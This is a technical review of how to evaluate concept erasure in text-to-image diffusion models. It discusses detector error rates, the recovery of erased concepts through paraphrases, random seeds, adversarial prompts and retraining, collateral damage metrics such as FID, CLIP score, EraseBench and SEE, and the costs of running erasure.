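Erasure papers rarely report how often their detectors are wrong. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found that a safety classifier flagged 12 of 1,000 pictures generated from harmless prompts. They attribute these to classifier noise, which would mean a false positive rate of about 1%. Detectors also miss concepts that are present; the WikiArt classifier in the UnlearnCanvas study failed to identify the style of about 15% of real test pictures. When Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, added heavy noise to generated pictures, NudeNet's average confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.25. An erased model that produces damaged pictures could therefore pass without having lost the concept.

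A low score after erasure also means little if the score was low before. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports 0% for cassette players after erasure, but ResNet-50 had recognised them in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures.

Suppose a developer generates 500 pictures with a model from which the concept has been fully erased, and the detector has a false positive rate of 5%. The detector will flag 25 pictures on average, but chance alone can move that number by ten in either direction. If it flags 30, the developer will report that 6% of the pictures still show the concept, although none of them do.

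If the detector's error rates are known, the developer can estimate the true rate. Let $q$ be the share of pictures flagged, $f$ the false positive rate and $s$ the share of real cases that the detector catches. Then

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With $q=0.06$, $f=0.05$ and $s=0.90$, the estimate is 0.01/0.85, or about 1.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the flagged share runs from 4.2% to 8.4%, which corresponds to a true rate between zero and about 4%. The result is consistent with complete erasure but can't confirm it, and it can't show that this model is worse than another with a reported rate of 5%.

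The correction works only if $f$ is estimated from pictures like those the erased model makes. A detector that rarely mistakes ordinary photographs for the sea may still label ESD's wavy textures "Sea". The developer should look through a sample of the erased model's pictures, both flagged and unflagged, and count the detector's mistakes.

### Names and paraphrases

Even the name test gives very different results for the same method. After erasing golf balls with UCE, Liu and Zhang still found them in 68.5% of pictures, while Komaei Koma and colleagues report 0.8%. Both papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ResNet-50. For churches erased with ESD, the two papers report 4.75% and 2.6%, while the original ESD paper reports 54.2%. Differences in settings or software probably explain much of this variation, so developers still need to test the model they plan to release, even if a score has been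 published for the method.

A broken model can also get a perfect erasure score. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) erased ten objects at once from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. UCE and a related method, RECE, reduced recognition of the objects to zero, but only because the edited models could no longer produce usable pictures.

Paraphrases and indirect prompts can show that a model still generates a concept even though it no longer responds to the concept's name. After Pham and colleagues erased Mario with ESD, a prompt describing a short Italian plumber in a red hat still produced much of Mario's likeness. Shi and colleagues point to EMMA, a benchmark that tests such implicit descriptions and also checks whether the model can still generate similar concepts. A very detailed description is a less reliable test, because a model could combine a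 plumber, a red hat and blue overalls without having seen Mario. Test prompts should describe the target as a user might, without listing every visible feature.

### Many starting noises

The same prompt can produce the concept from one random starting noise but not from another. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested this with 200 nudity prompts. They generated one picture per prompt with a fixed starting noise, then 20 more per prompt with different noises. They counted a picture as a failure if the detector Open-NSFW2 scored it above 0.5.

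They then looked only at prompts that had passed with the fixed noise. With other noises, nudity returned in 7% of the pictures for ESD, 25% for UCE and 55% for a method called Forget-Me-Not. The figures for the four methods they tried to improve, including ESD, ranged from 4% to 25%.

Testing one picture per prompt gave an overall failure rate for ESD similar to the rate from many pictures. ESD failed on 28 of 200 pictures with the fixed noise (14.0%) and 510 of 4,000 with other noise (12.75%). But a prompt that passes once is not necessarily safe. Even the original model passed on 31 prompts with the fixed noise, then produced nudity in 70% of the further pictures for those prompts.

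ESD's failures were concentrated in certain prompts. A return rate of 7% for the 172 prompts that passed the first time would account for about 240 of the 510 failures. The other 270 must have come from the 28 prompts that failed the first time, which means nearly half of their pictures failed. A developer can find such prompts by generating several pictures for each one. A prompt with a 7% failure rate would pass a single trial 93% of the time, but would pass 20 trials in a row only 23% of the time.

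The same work supports the earlier concern that examples generated during training stop showing the target. Komaei Koma and colleagues had the model generate 20 candidates at a time during training, scored them with NudeNet, and trained on the four that showed the most nudity. This reduced ESD's failures from 510 to 201 and those of ACE, another erasure method, from 491 to 60. Some failures remained, and sampling 20 noises per prompt can't rule out a rare noise that still produces the concept.

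### Prompts altered to provoke the concept

An ASR should be reported with a pre-ASR, because we can't learn much about an attack from a high ASR if the concept appears in most pictures without it. Deng and colleagues' results for ten objects erased together from SDXL show this problem. STEREO and AdvUnlearn are earlier methods designed to resist attacks, and AVCE is the paper's own method. The last column comes from an internal check, explained below, and lower values are better.

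| Method | Objects recognised, ordinary prompts | ASR, range over three attacks | Confidence in internal check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original SDXL | 87.2% | 97.6–99.2% | not reported |
| ESD | 77.8% | 84.7–92.2% | 0.85 |
| STEREO | 72.2% | 68.2–80.4% | 0.62 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.3% | 69.7–81.3% | 0.69 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 14.5–17.2% | 0.18 |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn barely erased the objects from SDXL, so their high ASRs mostly reflect weak erasure rather than a defence that failed under attack. These results can't support Deng and colleagues' argument that robust methods block adversarial prompts but leave the concept inside the network, because the methods didn't block ordinary prompts either. An example on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits the argument better, though it covers only golf balls, because the robust methods did lower the ASR there.

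An erasure method that resists attack on one model may not resist it on another. For nudity, the UDA attack succeeded against AdvUnlearn 16.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in tests by Kusumba and colleagues, but 72.4% of the time on SDXL, in tests by Deng and colleagues.

A low ASR shows only that particular attacks failed. In the earlier Van Gogh test, STEREO withstood attacks on the prompt or its encoding much better than the attack that used no text.

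### Checks of internal representations

As Shi and colleagues describe, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tests whether a model has lost a concept or only avoids it, using prompts, visual context, disturbed denoising paths and classifier guidance. A model that only avoids the concept for certain prompts should produce it again when something other than those prompts guides it toward the concept.

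Deng and colleagues check whether the concept is gone by giving the erased model visual context. They generate 50 pictures of the target with the original model and add noise up to 60% of the way through the schedule. The erased model then denoises these pictures with an empty prompt, and a classifier reports its confidence that the results show the target. On SDXL, this confidence averaged 0.85 for ESD and 0.18 for AVCE. They also report a retrieval score, but they define it as similarity to the original picture while treating higher values as better erasure, so the classifier's confidence is easier to interpret.

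The noisy pictures still contain a lot of information. Under Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the latent keeps about 40% of its original strength at that point. A model never trained on golf balls might still turn a blurred white ball into an image that a classifier labels as a golf ball. Without results for such a model, it is unclear how much of ESD's 0.85 comes from the concept remaining in the model.

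Shi and colleagues (not the ReTrack team) intervene inside the network with a method called SAE-Audit. Like PEAK, it uses sparse autoencoders to break the network's activations into features. To find features linked to cats, they compare the original model's responses to pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they say "cat" or "dog". They pick 30 of these features whose response weakened after erasure and add the original model's response on them back into the erased model while it generates pictures. As a control, they add the same values to randomly chosen features.

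They tried this on six erasure methods and 13 concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough successfully erased examples to test. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than in the control and the detector scores also passed a significance test. They recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations with one rule for choosing where to intervene, and in 37 with another. At least one of the rules worked in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

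These figures are probably too high, because the researchers had already seen results on the test scenes when they made some design choices. For cats erased with UCE, the concept returned in 76% of pictures in the original experiment. In a new test with the intervention fixed in advance, it returned in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with none of 48 in the control. In a small test on FLUX, it returned in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 in the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

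The detectors also accepted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. Three human raters checked a sample of the cat pictures and found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the intervention and 1 of 20 controls. Their ratings are better evidence than the detector results that the method can restore a whole cat, but they cover only one concept and one erasure method.

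SAE-Audit can't show how much of the concept the erased model has kept, because the added response comes from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that adding this response could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, and they conclude that how much information the erased model retained is unresolved.

According to both studies, erasure is weak when it changes only the connection between text and image. Deng and colleagues report that the cross-attention weights that carry the text make up 2.23% of the image network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL. AVCE edits the self-attention layers as well. But Shi and colleagues also recovered five concepts erased with ESD-u, which doesn't change cross-attention, so editing other weights isn't enough by itself.

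### Brief retraining

Liu and Zhang tested whether short retraining could restore ten objects and five artists' styles after erasure with ESD or UCE. One procedure used a few pictures of the target and 500 training steps. The other used guidance from a model's own predictions and about 200 steps. For the one object they timed, both took under seven minutes on a single graphics card. These are the average recognition rates for the ten objects:

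| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | Retrained with guidance | Retrained with pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

ESD had erased the objects almost completely according to the name test, yet guidance brought recognition back to its original level. Anyone who can download and fine-tune such a model could probably undo the erasure. This is a serious weakness for an openly released model, but it matters less for a company that keeps the weights private and accepts only prompts from users.

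The results are weaker evidence that the concepts had stayed in the network. The picture-based procedure, DreamBooth, is a standard way to teach a model something new, so recovery alone doesn't show whether the concept had remained or was learned from the pictures. The paper's notation doesn't make clear whether the other procedure's guidance comes from the erased model or the original. If it comes from the original, the retraining may have copied the concept back.

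A developer could retrain the erased model on pictures of the target and, as a control, separately retrain it on the same number of pictures of an equally complex object that it has never been able to draw. If the target returns much faster than the model learns the control object, some of the concept probably remained. If the target doesn't return, that result also needs careful interpretation, because retraining can itself do damage. After UCE, for example, retraining with pictures reduced the recognition of golf balls from 68.5% to 15%.

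The results for styles are hard to use. Liu and Zhang measured them by the CLIP similarity between picture and description. For Caravaggio, this was 0.226 before erasure and 0.971 after retraining an ESD-erased model with pictures. CLIP similarity rarely gets much above 0.35, even for good matches, so the 0.971 may come from a different calculation.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the concept

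A model that never trained on a concept would show what score to expect when no knowledge of it remains, and that score need not be the lowest possible. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Score Forgetting Distillation scored slightly lower than retraining, but this doesn't mean it removed more knowledge.

The closest evidence for text-to-image models comes from Friedrich and colleagues, although they didn't study erasure. They trained the same model from scratch on sets of about eight million images with different shares of unsafe images, then tested each version with 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe pictures and 1,000 harmless ones. When the training set contained the natural share of unsafe images, 1.2%, a classifier flagged 20.6% of the outputs. Removing every flagged image from the training set lowered this only to 16.6%.

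Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to the text encoder, which had learned about unsafe content from other data. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder modified for safety, lowered the rate to 9.6%. The training set may also contribute, because the classifier that judged the outputs had also filtered the training images, and any unsafe images it missed would have stayed in. The model may also combine harmless things it has learned into an unsafe picture. "Unsafe" here covers nine categories, from nudity to disasters, so the 16.6% can't serve as a baseline for erasing any one of them.

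Still, the result suggests that zero is the wrong reference point for strong tests. If a model never trained on images of the target produces something like it in 10% of adversarial tests, an erased model with the same score may have lost everything it learned from such images. A developer who wants the model to produce no such pictures can still aim for zero, but that means removing more than what the model learned from images of the target.

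Retraining a commercial model for this comparison would cost too much, but researchers could train two small models, one on data that includes a concept and one on data without it. They could then erase the concept from the first model and run the same noise, internal and retraining tests on both. The difference between their scores would measure what erasure leaves behind much better than the erased model's score alone.

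### When the test shares the training set's gaps

Circularity arises when the test material comes from the same generator as the training images. Suppose a developer erases a concept using pictures that the model generated, nearly all photographs, and then trains a detector on more pictures from the same prompts. The erased model still produces the concept in 10% of tests, 2% as photographs and 8% as drawings. If the detector catches 95% of the photographs but only 20% of the drawings, it will report

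$$0.95\times2\%+0.20\times8\%=3.5\%$$

If the training set, the test prompts and the detector all lack drawings, the test can't show whether the model can still produce drawings of the concept.

Reference pictures can also cause a check to miss part of a concept. Deng and colleagues start their internal check from pictures that the original model generated for the concept's name, so it provides little evidence about forms that the name rarely produces. AVCE also uses signals from this kind of check during training, which gives it an advantage over the other methods in the table. Its low ASRs are more independent evidence because they come from separate attacks. Komaei Koma and colleagues avoided one form of circularity by training with NudeNet and testing with Open-NSFW2. They also had people check 2,000 pictures per method and reported close agreement with the automatic results.

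Before training, a developer should set aside both generated and collected images for testing. Someone who hasn't seen the training prompts can write new prompts for the generated set, and a different image model can produce some of the images. The collected set should include media and settings that the generator seldom produces, and exclude copies of training images.

Generated and collected images can both be used to measure how often the detector misses each form of the concept. Captions of the collected images, with and without the concept's name, make good test prompts for the erased model, and those images can also be starting points for an internal check. If a model trained on generated images passes on generated images but fails on collected ones, its training set probably missed some forms of the concept. If a model trained on collected images fails only on generated ones, its training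 set probably lacked forms that the model itself produces.

The developer should keep part of each set for a single final test. Once test results have influenced the choice of prompts, thresholds or training settings, passing a test on the same images is weaker evidence that the concept is gone.

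## Measuring damage to everything else

A broken model can pass the tests for the target concept, so the developer also has to check prompts that erasure wasn't meant to affect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) names two usual measures for this, FID for picture quality and CLIP score for how well pictures match their prompts.

### What the scores compare

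FID compares two sets of pictures. An image classifier called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, or features. The program fits a Gaussian to each set, with a mean $\mu$ for the average features and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for how they vary together, and calculates

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare generated pictures with real ones. FID does not account for which prompt produced which picture. If erasure made a model draw dogs for "cat" and cats for "dog", the set as a whole could look the same, and FID would stay near zero.

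FID also depends on the number of pictures. With a small sample, it is well above zero even if both sets come from the same source, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) shows that no unbiased estimate of it exists. That paper proposes the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same features in pairs:

$$\text{KID}=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),\qquad k(x,y)=\Big(\tfrac{1}{d}x^\top y+1\Big)^3$$

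Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two different pictures from one set, $y$ and $y'$ come from the other set, and $d$ is the number of features. If the two sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel. KID has an unbiased estimator, but its estimates are noisy when the sample is small. In one test with 2,000 pictures, KID was close to zero while FID was still large.

Tests of related concepts often use few pictures, which makes their scores less reliable. *SPEED* (2025) reports FID from 800 pictures per object or character and 300 per artistic style. Three hundred pictures are too few to determine how FID's 2,048 features vary together, so these scores are useful only for comparing methods tested with the same number of pictures. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses CMMD, a kernel distance like KID but computed on CLIP features. The paper uses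 25 pictures per related concept, so the score for any single concept is probably noisy.

CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of a picture and its prompt, averaged over many pictures. It would reveal the swapped cats and dogs, but it may not reveal changes that leave the subject recognisable. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) found that *Ablating Concepts* and *Selective Amnesia* raised FID markedly while CLIP score stayed close to the original model's. Both methods train on pictures that the model made, so using such pictures doesn't by itself guarantee unchanged outputs.

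Researchers disagree about how to read CLIP score for the erased concept. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) treats a lower score as stronger erasure, whereas *SPEED* warns that a further drop after the concept is gone usually means over-erasure. The warning makes sense, because a picture of another cartoon dog would probably score higher for "Snoopy" than a blank picture, though neither shows him. FID has a similar limit on the erased concept. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) points out that a visible change in the pictures doesn't confirm that the concept is gone.

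### Photographs or the original model's pictures

Papers that report FID on captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, can measure different things because they use different reference images. *Beyond Text Prompts* compares the erased model's pictures with real photographs, which measures realism, while *TRCE* (2025) compares them with the original model's pictures, which measures how much the model's behaviour has changed.

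The choice of reference images can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose each picture has a single feature, with the same spread in every set, so FID is the squared difference between the averages. Photographs average 0 and the original model's pictures average 2.

| Model | Average feature | Distance to photographs | Distance to the original's pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
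| Original | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Erased, with model-generated retain images | 2.1 | 4.41 | 0.01 |
| Erased, with ordinary training on photographs | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Training on the model's own pictures scores best when the results are compared with the original model's pictures and worst when they are compared with photographs. A developer who wants users to notice no difference should use the original model's pictures as the reference. One who wants better pictures should use photographs, because a corrected picture of Tokyo Tower would count as damage if compared with the original model's version.

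In the Co-Erasing paper, Li and colleagues report an FID of 14.77 for unedited Stable Diffusion. The score would be zero if they had compared the model's pictures with themselves, so the reference images were probably photographs. If so, generated images beat scraped ones in their comparison without the advantage of a reference set made by the same model.

In *TRCE*, however, even an unchanged model would score above zero, because the paper compares 3,000 pictures from the erased model with the original model's full set for 30,000 captions.

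### Why everyday captions miss nearby damage

Suppose one caption in 200 mentions a camera, and erasing guns lowers the CLIP score for those captions from 0.30 to 0.20. The average over all captions falls by only 0.0005, which would be lost to rounding in most papers.

*Beyond Text Prompts* addresses this with a metric called Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation (MCP). It tests things that resemble the target in shape or appear in similar settings but are not the target, such as cameras when the target is a gun. The paper gives no formula, but the scores appear to be the share of pictures in which CLIP recognises the requested object. These are the results after erasing guns:

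| Method | FID | CLIP score | Phone | Camera | Umbrella |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | not reported | not reported | 98.0% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| ESD | 31.8 | 0.302 | 79.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| UCE | 35.6 | 0.312 | 93.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Co-Erasing | 35.9 | 0.304 | 53.1% | 39.7% | 55.6% |
| TICoE | 30.9 | 0.304 | 95.9% | 92.1% | 96.3% |

Co-Erasing and TICoE have the same CLIP score but differ by 52 points on cameras. FID is no better a measure of the damage. UCE and Co-Erasing have nearly the same FID, but UCE preserves cameras far better, and ESD has a lower FID than UCE even though it harms cameras more.

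Most of the camera scores for the erased models correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 63. If each score is based on 63 pictures, the 95% confidence intervals are 28–52% for Co-Erasing and 83–97% for TICoE. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the test can't rule out that TICoE did some harm.

The prompts also need checking, because one of the five example prompts for "camera" describes a fashion portrait and never mentions a camera. TICoE's developers chose the related objects themselves, so an independent list would be a fairer test of their method.

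MCP also shows that training with varied wording can damage other concepts. When the researchers gave every method the same gun-related phrases, UCE's MCP score, apparently for cameras, fell from 87.3% to 39.7%, and ESD's fell from 68.3% to 60.3%.

### EraseBench

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built EraseBench to test related concepts systematically. It covers over 100 concepts and four kinds of relation:

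- Visually similar objects: after erasing "cat", can the model still draw a tiger?
- Similar artists: after erasing Van Gogh, can it still imitate Cézanne?
- Members of the same larger category: after erasing "goldfish", can it still draw a guppy?
- Pairs that often occur together: after erasing "sun" from "sun and moon", can it still draw the moon?

A language model helped propose the concepts, and people removed any that image models drew poorly. The results therefore don't cover rarer concepts, which may be easier to damage. Each concept has at least ten prompts, with ten pictures per prompt.

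Amara and colleagues tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the target, other names for it, and related concepts that should have survived. Receler adds small "eraser" modules and trains them against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Similar objects: target / other names / related | Similar artists: target / other names / related |
| --- | --- | --- |
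| Original model | 86.5% / 90.2% / 85.0% | 72.3% / 80.7% / 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% / 50.5% / 65.9% | 15.1% / 61.9% / 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% / 68.3% / 82.7% | 21.1% / 52.2% / 61.0% |
| Receler | 8.1% / 20.0% / 65.4% | 8.7% / 45.3% / 22.8% |
| MACE | 15.6% / 37.7% / 66.4% | 20.2% / 36.7% / 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% / 39.1% / 64.3% | 14.5% / 37.4% / 27.4% |

UCE damaged related objects the least, but it also removed the least of the target. Erasure damaged artists' styles more than objects. Receler reduced recognition of related artists from 69.0% to 22.8%, so a developer who used it to remove one painter's style might also lose the styles of most of that painter's contemporaries. Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt wherever a method needed an anchor, and some methods might have done better with a well-chosen anchor.

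A recognisable picture can still have visible faults, so the evaluation also used a model trained on people's ratings of generated pictures, which gives higher scores to pictures with fewer faults. Erasing "cat" with UCE, MACE or AdvUnlearn lowered the score for related concepts from 87.7 to between 72 and 75. UCE had the lowest of the three scores, even though it preserved recognition best. It did better than the other two when "goat", "lock" or "goldfish" was erased, but its score still fell by 6 to 10 points. The faults included misplaced body parts, cropped subjects and a lack of sharpness.

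In another check, a vision-language model answered questions about each picture, such as whether it contained a particular object. For prompts without the erased concept, the share of correct answers fell from 77.6% to 74.3% for UCE, 68.6% for AdvUnlearn and 67.9% for MACE. Eleven people from the researchers' institution also compared pairs of pictures, one from the original model and one from a model with a concept erased. They preferred the quality of the original model's pictures and saw fewer distortions in them. Their answers were closer to neutral on whether UCE's pictures matched the prompt, which fits UCE's small drop in correct answers.

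Protecting related concepts can also weaken erasure. When Amara and colleagues added cats' close relatives to the retain set one by one, the model's images of those animals improved, but the erased cat gradually reappeared.

### The SEE benchmark

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) arranges its SEE benchmark as a tree. A category such as "vehicle" contains objects such as "car", and each object has variants such as "small red metallic car". A prompt can name one of three sizes or leave size out, and the same goes for colour and material, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts. The 79 objects give 5,056 prompts, and Saha and colleagues generated four pictures for each.

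Erasing a concept should remove everything below it in the tree and leave the rest intact. Before erasure, CLIP recognised 92% of the concepts that should survive. Afterwards it recognised 67% with UCE and between 53% and 58% with the five other methods. The losses were greatest for concepts closest to the target. For example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the tested methods left the model unable to produce a blue chair.

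These averages include concepts far from the target, yet most are lower than EraseBench's results for closely related objects. The detailed prompts may explain part of the difference, since "a small red wooden car" includes more details that a model can get wrong than "a car" does.

The benchmark also tests evasion, which means getting an erased category back by asking for a specific example of it. After Saha and colleagues erased "food", all six models still produced pizza when asked for "a large pizza". In seven of the eleven categories, every method left the category recognisable in more than 80% of pictures. For vehicles, even the most effective method, MACE, only lowered the rate from 95.7% to 91.6%.

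These results are a serious problem for anyone who erases a broad category by name alone. They matter less for some of the other categories, which come from the way COCO groups objects. For example, "outdoor" includes benches and traffic lights, but few people who asked a developer to erase "outdoor" would expect benches to disappear.

A third test measures how often attributes move to the wrong object. After erasing "couch", Saha and colleagues might prompt the model for "a blue couch and a potted plant" and check whether the plant turns blue. The original model gave the second object the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures. After erasure, the rate ranged from 52% for UCE to 61% for SPM, the method from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*.

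Some of this increase may be unavoidable. Once the couch is missing, the word "blue" can describe only the plant. Prompting the original model with "blue and a potted plant" would show how often this happens without erasure.

### Which names should go and which should stay

A related name can refer to the target itself or to a different concept. Xue and colleagues, whose method CRCE uses related prompts in training, call names that refer to the target coreferential. A developer erasing Mickey Mouse should also erase coreferential names such as "Disney's iconic mascot", but should preserve Bugs Bunny. A test that treated both kinds of name alike would count either successful erasure of "Disney's iconic mascot" as damage or damage to Bugs Bunny as success.

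They had a language model write both lists for 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. Each concept has 15 names to erase and 15 to keep. The distance between CLIP's text encodings would have been a poor substitute, because it puts "dog" closer to "cat" (0.419) than to "guide dog" (0.539). SEE's curves are harder to interpret for the same reason, since one of its two measures of closeness uses those encodings.

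Xue and colleagues kept some names out of training and used a vision-language model to check the pictures. For objects, it found the requested concept at these rates:

| Method | Target | Unseen names to erase | Unseen names to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 83.3% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| ESD | 3.3% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| UCE | 1.3% | 8.4% | 14.6% |
| Receler | 2.4% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
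| CRCE | 1.3% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

CRCE preserved other objects almost perfectly, but about a quarter of the alternative names not used in training still produced the erased concept. Only 12.8% of the names used in training did, so testing those alone would have understated the failure rate by about half. MACE removed far more of the unseen names but scored 11 points lower on preserving other objects, which could be better for a developer who cares most about removal.

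The celebrity results are weaker evidence about alternative names, because even the original model produced the right person for only 17.9% of the unseen ones.

UCE's results also depend heavily on the test. It kept 82.7% of related objects recognisable in EraseBench but only 14.6% here, although both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts, prompts and detectors differed, and the UCE settings may have too.

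### Why a combined score needs its parts

Some papers combine erasure and preservation in a single number. Let $\text{Acc}_e$ be the detection rate for erased concepts and $\text{Acc}_s$ the rate for kept ones. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share successfully erased and the share successfully kept:

$$H=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Acc}_e}+\dfrac{1}{\text{Acc}_s}}$$

In tests that Li and colleagues report for MACE, erasing "dog" left $\text{Acc}_e$ at 6.37% and $\text{Acc}_s$ at 86.885%:

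$$H=\frac{2}{1/0.9363+1/0.86885}=\frac{2}{1.068+1.151}=0.901$$

When MACE erased five objects together, the rates were 7.80% and 12.57%:

$$H=\frac{2}{1/0.922+1/0.1257}=\frac{2}{1.085+7.955}=0.221$$

Erasure was almost as thorough in the second case, but the model could hardly draw the objects it should have kept. The ordinary average of 0.922 and 0.1257 is 0.524, which would make this failure look like a moderate success, whereas the harmonic mean stays low when either value is low.

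But a reader can't tell from $H$ which part failed. A model that erased almost nothing and damaged little, with an $\text{Acc}_e$ of 87.43% and an $\text{Acc}_s$ of 92.2%, would also score 0.221. The first model is useless for ordinary work and the second is unsafe to release as an erased model, so a developer needs both rates to know what to fix.

A perfect result can also score below 1. In EraseBench, CLIP recognised related artists in only 69.0% of the original model's pictures. If a method removed the target completely and left those artists untouched, $H$ would be 2/(1 + 1/0.69), or 0.82. Papers should therefore report the original model's rates as well.

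Adding more parts to the score doesn't solve the problem. Amara and colleagues use a harmonic mean of three rates, which also counts the removal of other names for the target. For similar artists, their published rates give nearly equal scores for ESD (47.7 out of 100) and AdvUnlearn (46.8). Yet ESD left 62% of the other names working, compared with 37% for AdvUnlearn, and kept 40% of related artists recognisable, compared with 27%. A developer worried about reworded prompts would prefer AdvUnlearn, while one who has to protect other painters' styles would prefer ESD.

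## Comparing costs and running a fair test

Generating the pictures is one of the quickest parts of erasure. *Beyond Text Prompts* reports that an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, generates about one picture a second, so the 200 pictures for its method, TICoE, take a little over three minutes. Collecting pictures takes far more work because people have to find them, check them and clear the rights.

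### Running times

When *Beyond Text Prompts* gave every method the same gun-related phrases, erasure took 2 minutes with UCE, which needs no images, and 44 minutes with ESD, which generates its examples during training. TICoE and Co-Erasing, which both use a fixed set of generated images, took 52 and 121 minutes. The paper doesn't say whether those two times include generating the images, but adding three minutes for that would change little. A developer can't predict training time from the image source alone. TICoE took longer than ESD even though it generates nothing during training, probably because it trains a small transformer alongside the image network.

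Kumari and colleagues report that *Ablating Concepts* takes about five minutes per concept, which appears to cover training only. They used two A6000 cards, on which 100 training steps took three minutes. They generated their 1,000 training pictures with 200 denoising steps each, or 200,000 steps in all. If each card runs 50 steps a second, enough for one 50-step picture, generating the training pictures would take about 33 minutes on two cards. A first run would then take nearly 40 minutes, not much less than ESD.

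The differences grow when a request names many people. *SPEED* timed five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked the results with a celebrity detector. UCE, RECE and SPEED edit the weights by formula, using only text.

| Method | Time for 10 celebrities | Time for 100 | Erased celebrities still recognised (of 100) | Other celebrities still recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 1.5 s | 2.1 s | 0.0% | 20.9% |
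| RECE | 2.5 s | 11.0 s | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| SPEED | 3.8 s | 5.0 s | 5.9% | 85.5% |
| MACE | 207 s | 1,736 s | 4.8% | 80.2% |
| *Ablating Concepts* | 900 s | 9,000 s | 42.9% | 58.8% |

The detector recognised the second group in 89.7% of the original model's pictures, so UCE's two-second edit did a lot of damage. SPEED avoided most of this damage by limiting its edit to directions that hardly affect the concepts on its retain list. The list takes little work to make because it contains only names. For fictional characters, a script collected 1,352 names from Wikipedia by page views.

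The times for *Ablating Concepts* are exactly 90 seconds per celebrity, so they were probably scaled up from a single measurement. They are also too short to include generating 1,000 images for each celebrity.

Published times for UCE range from 1.5 seconds for these ten celebrities to two minutes for guns and ten minutes in Fuchi and Takagi's comparison. Some of these times may include loading the model or encoding a long list of concepts to keep. A developer can get a reliable figure by timing the whole job, including image generation, on their own machine.

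### What a set of images costs

Denoising steps are easier to compare than minutes because they don't depend on the graphics card. Suppose a finished picture takes 50 steps. A fixed set of 200 pictures then takes 10,000 steps, and a set of 1,000 takes 50,000. An on-the-fly method that makes 1,000 updates, with an average of 25 denoising steps for each, takes 25,000 steps in every run. This calculation leaves out the training updates, which both approaches also need.

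The set of 200 is therefore cheaper from the first run. The set of 1,000 costs as much as two on-the-fly runs and becomes cheaper at the third. In general, a fixed set is cheaper once the number of runs $r$ satisfies

$$r>\frac{n\,s}{k\,u\,\bar s}$$

where $n$ is the number of usable pictures, $s$ the steps per picture, $k$ the share of pictures that pass the filter, $u$ the number of updates and $\bar s$ the average steps per update. The filter can matter more than the size of the set. If only 5% of pictures pass, as with the strictest rule for cassette players, 200 usable pictures require 4,000 attempts and 200,000 steps. The fixed set then becomes cheaper only at the ninth run.

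Nine runs is not unusual for a developer who is choosing a learning rate or repeating a result with different random seeds. But a generated set is specific to one concept and one model. If the developer moves to a newer model, the old images are in effect collected images, because the new model didn't generate them.

Using a one-step generator also moves much of the training to the start. In one variant of Score Forgetting Distillation, Chen and colleagues used 50,000 training steps to turn a small CIFAR-10 model into a one-step generator. Erasing a class then took about 1,500 more. If ten requests each started from the same generator, the average would be about 6,500 steps per request, including the initial training. They consider this variant practical when requests change over time or are urgent.

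Labour costs much more than computation, but erasure papers rarely report labour costs. The illustrative budget below covers 200 usable pictures of a lawful concept, at assumed prices of $1 an hour for the graphics card, $40 an hour for staff and $5 per licence.

| Item | Generated | Collected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing prompts or searching | $40 (one hour) | $133 (one minute each) |
| Graphics card | under $1 | none |
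| Checking | $13 (six seconds each) | $133 (one minute each) |
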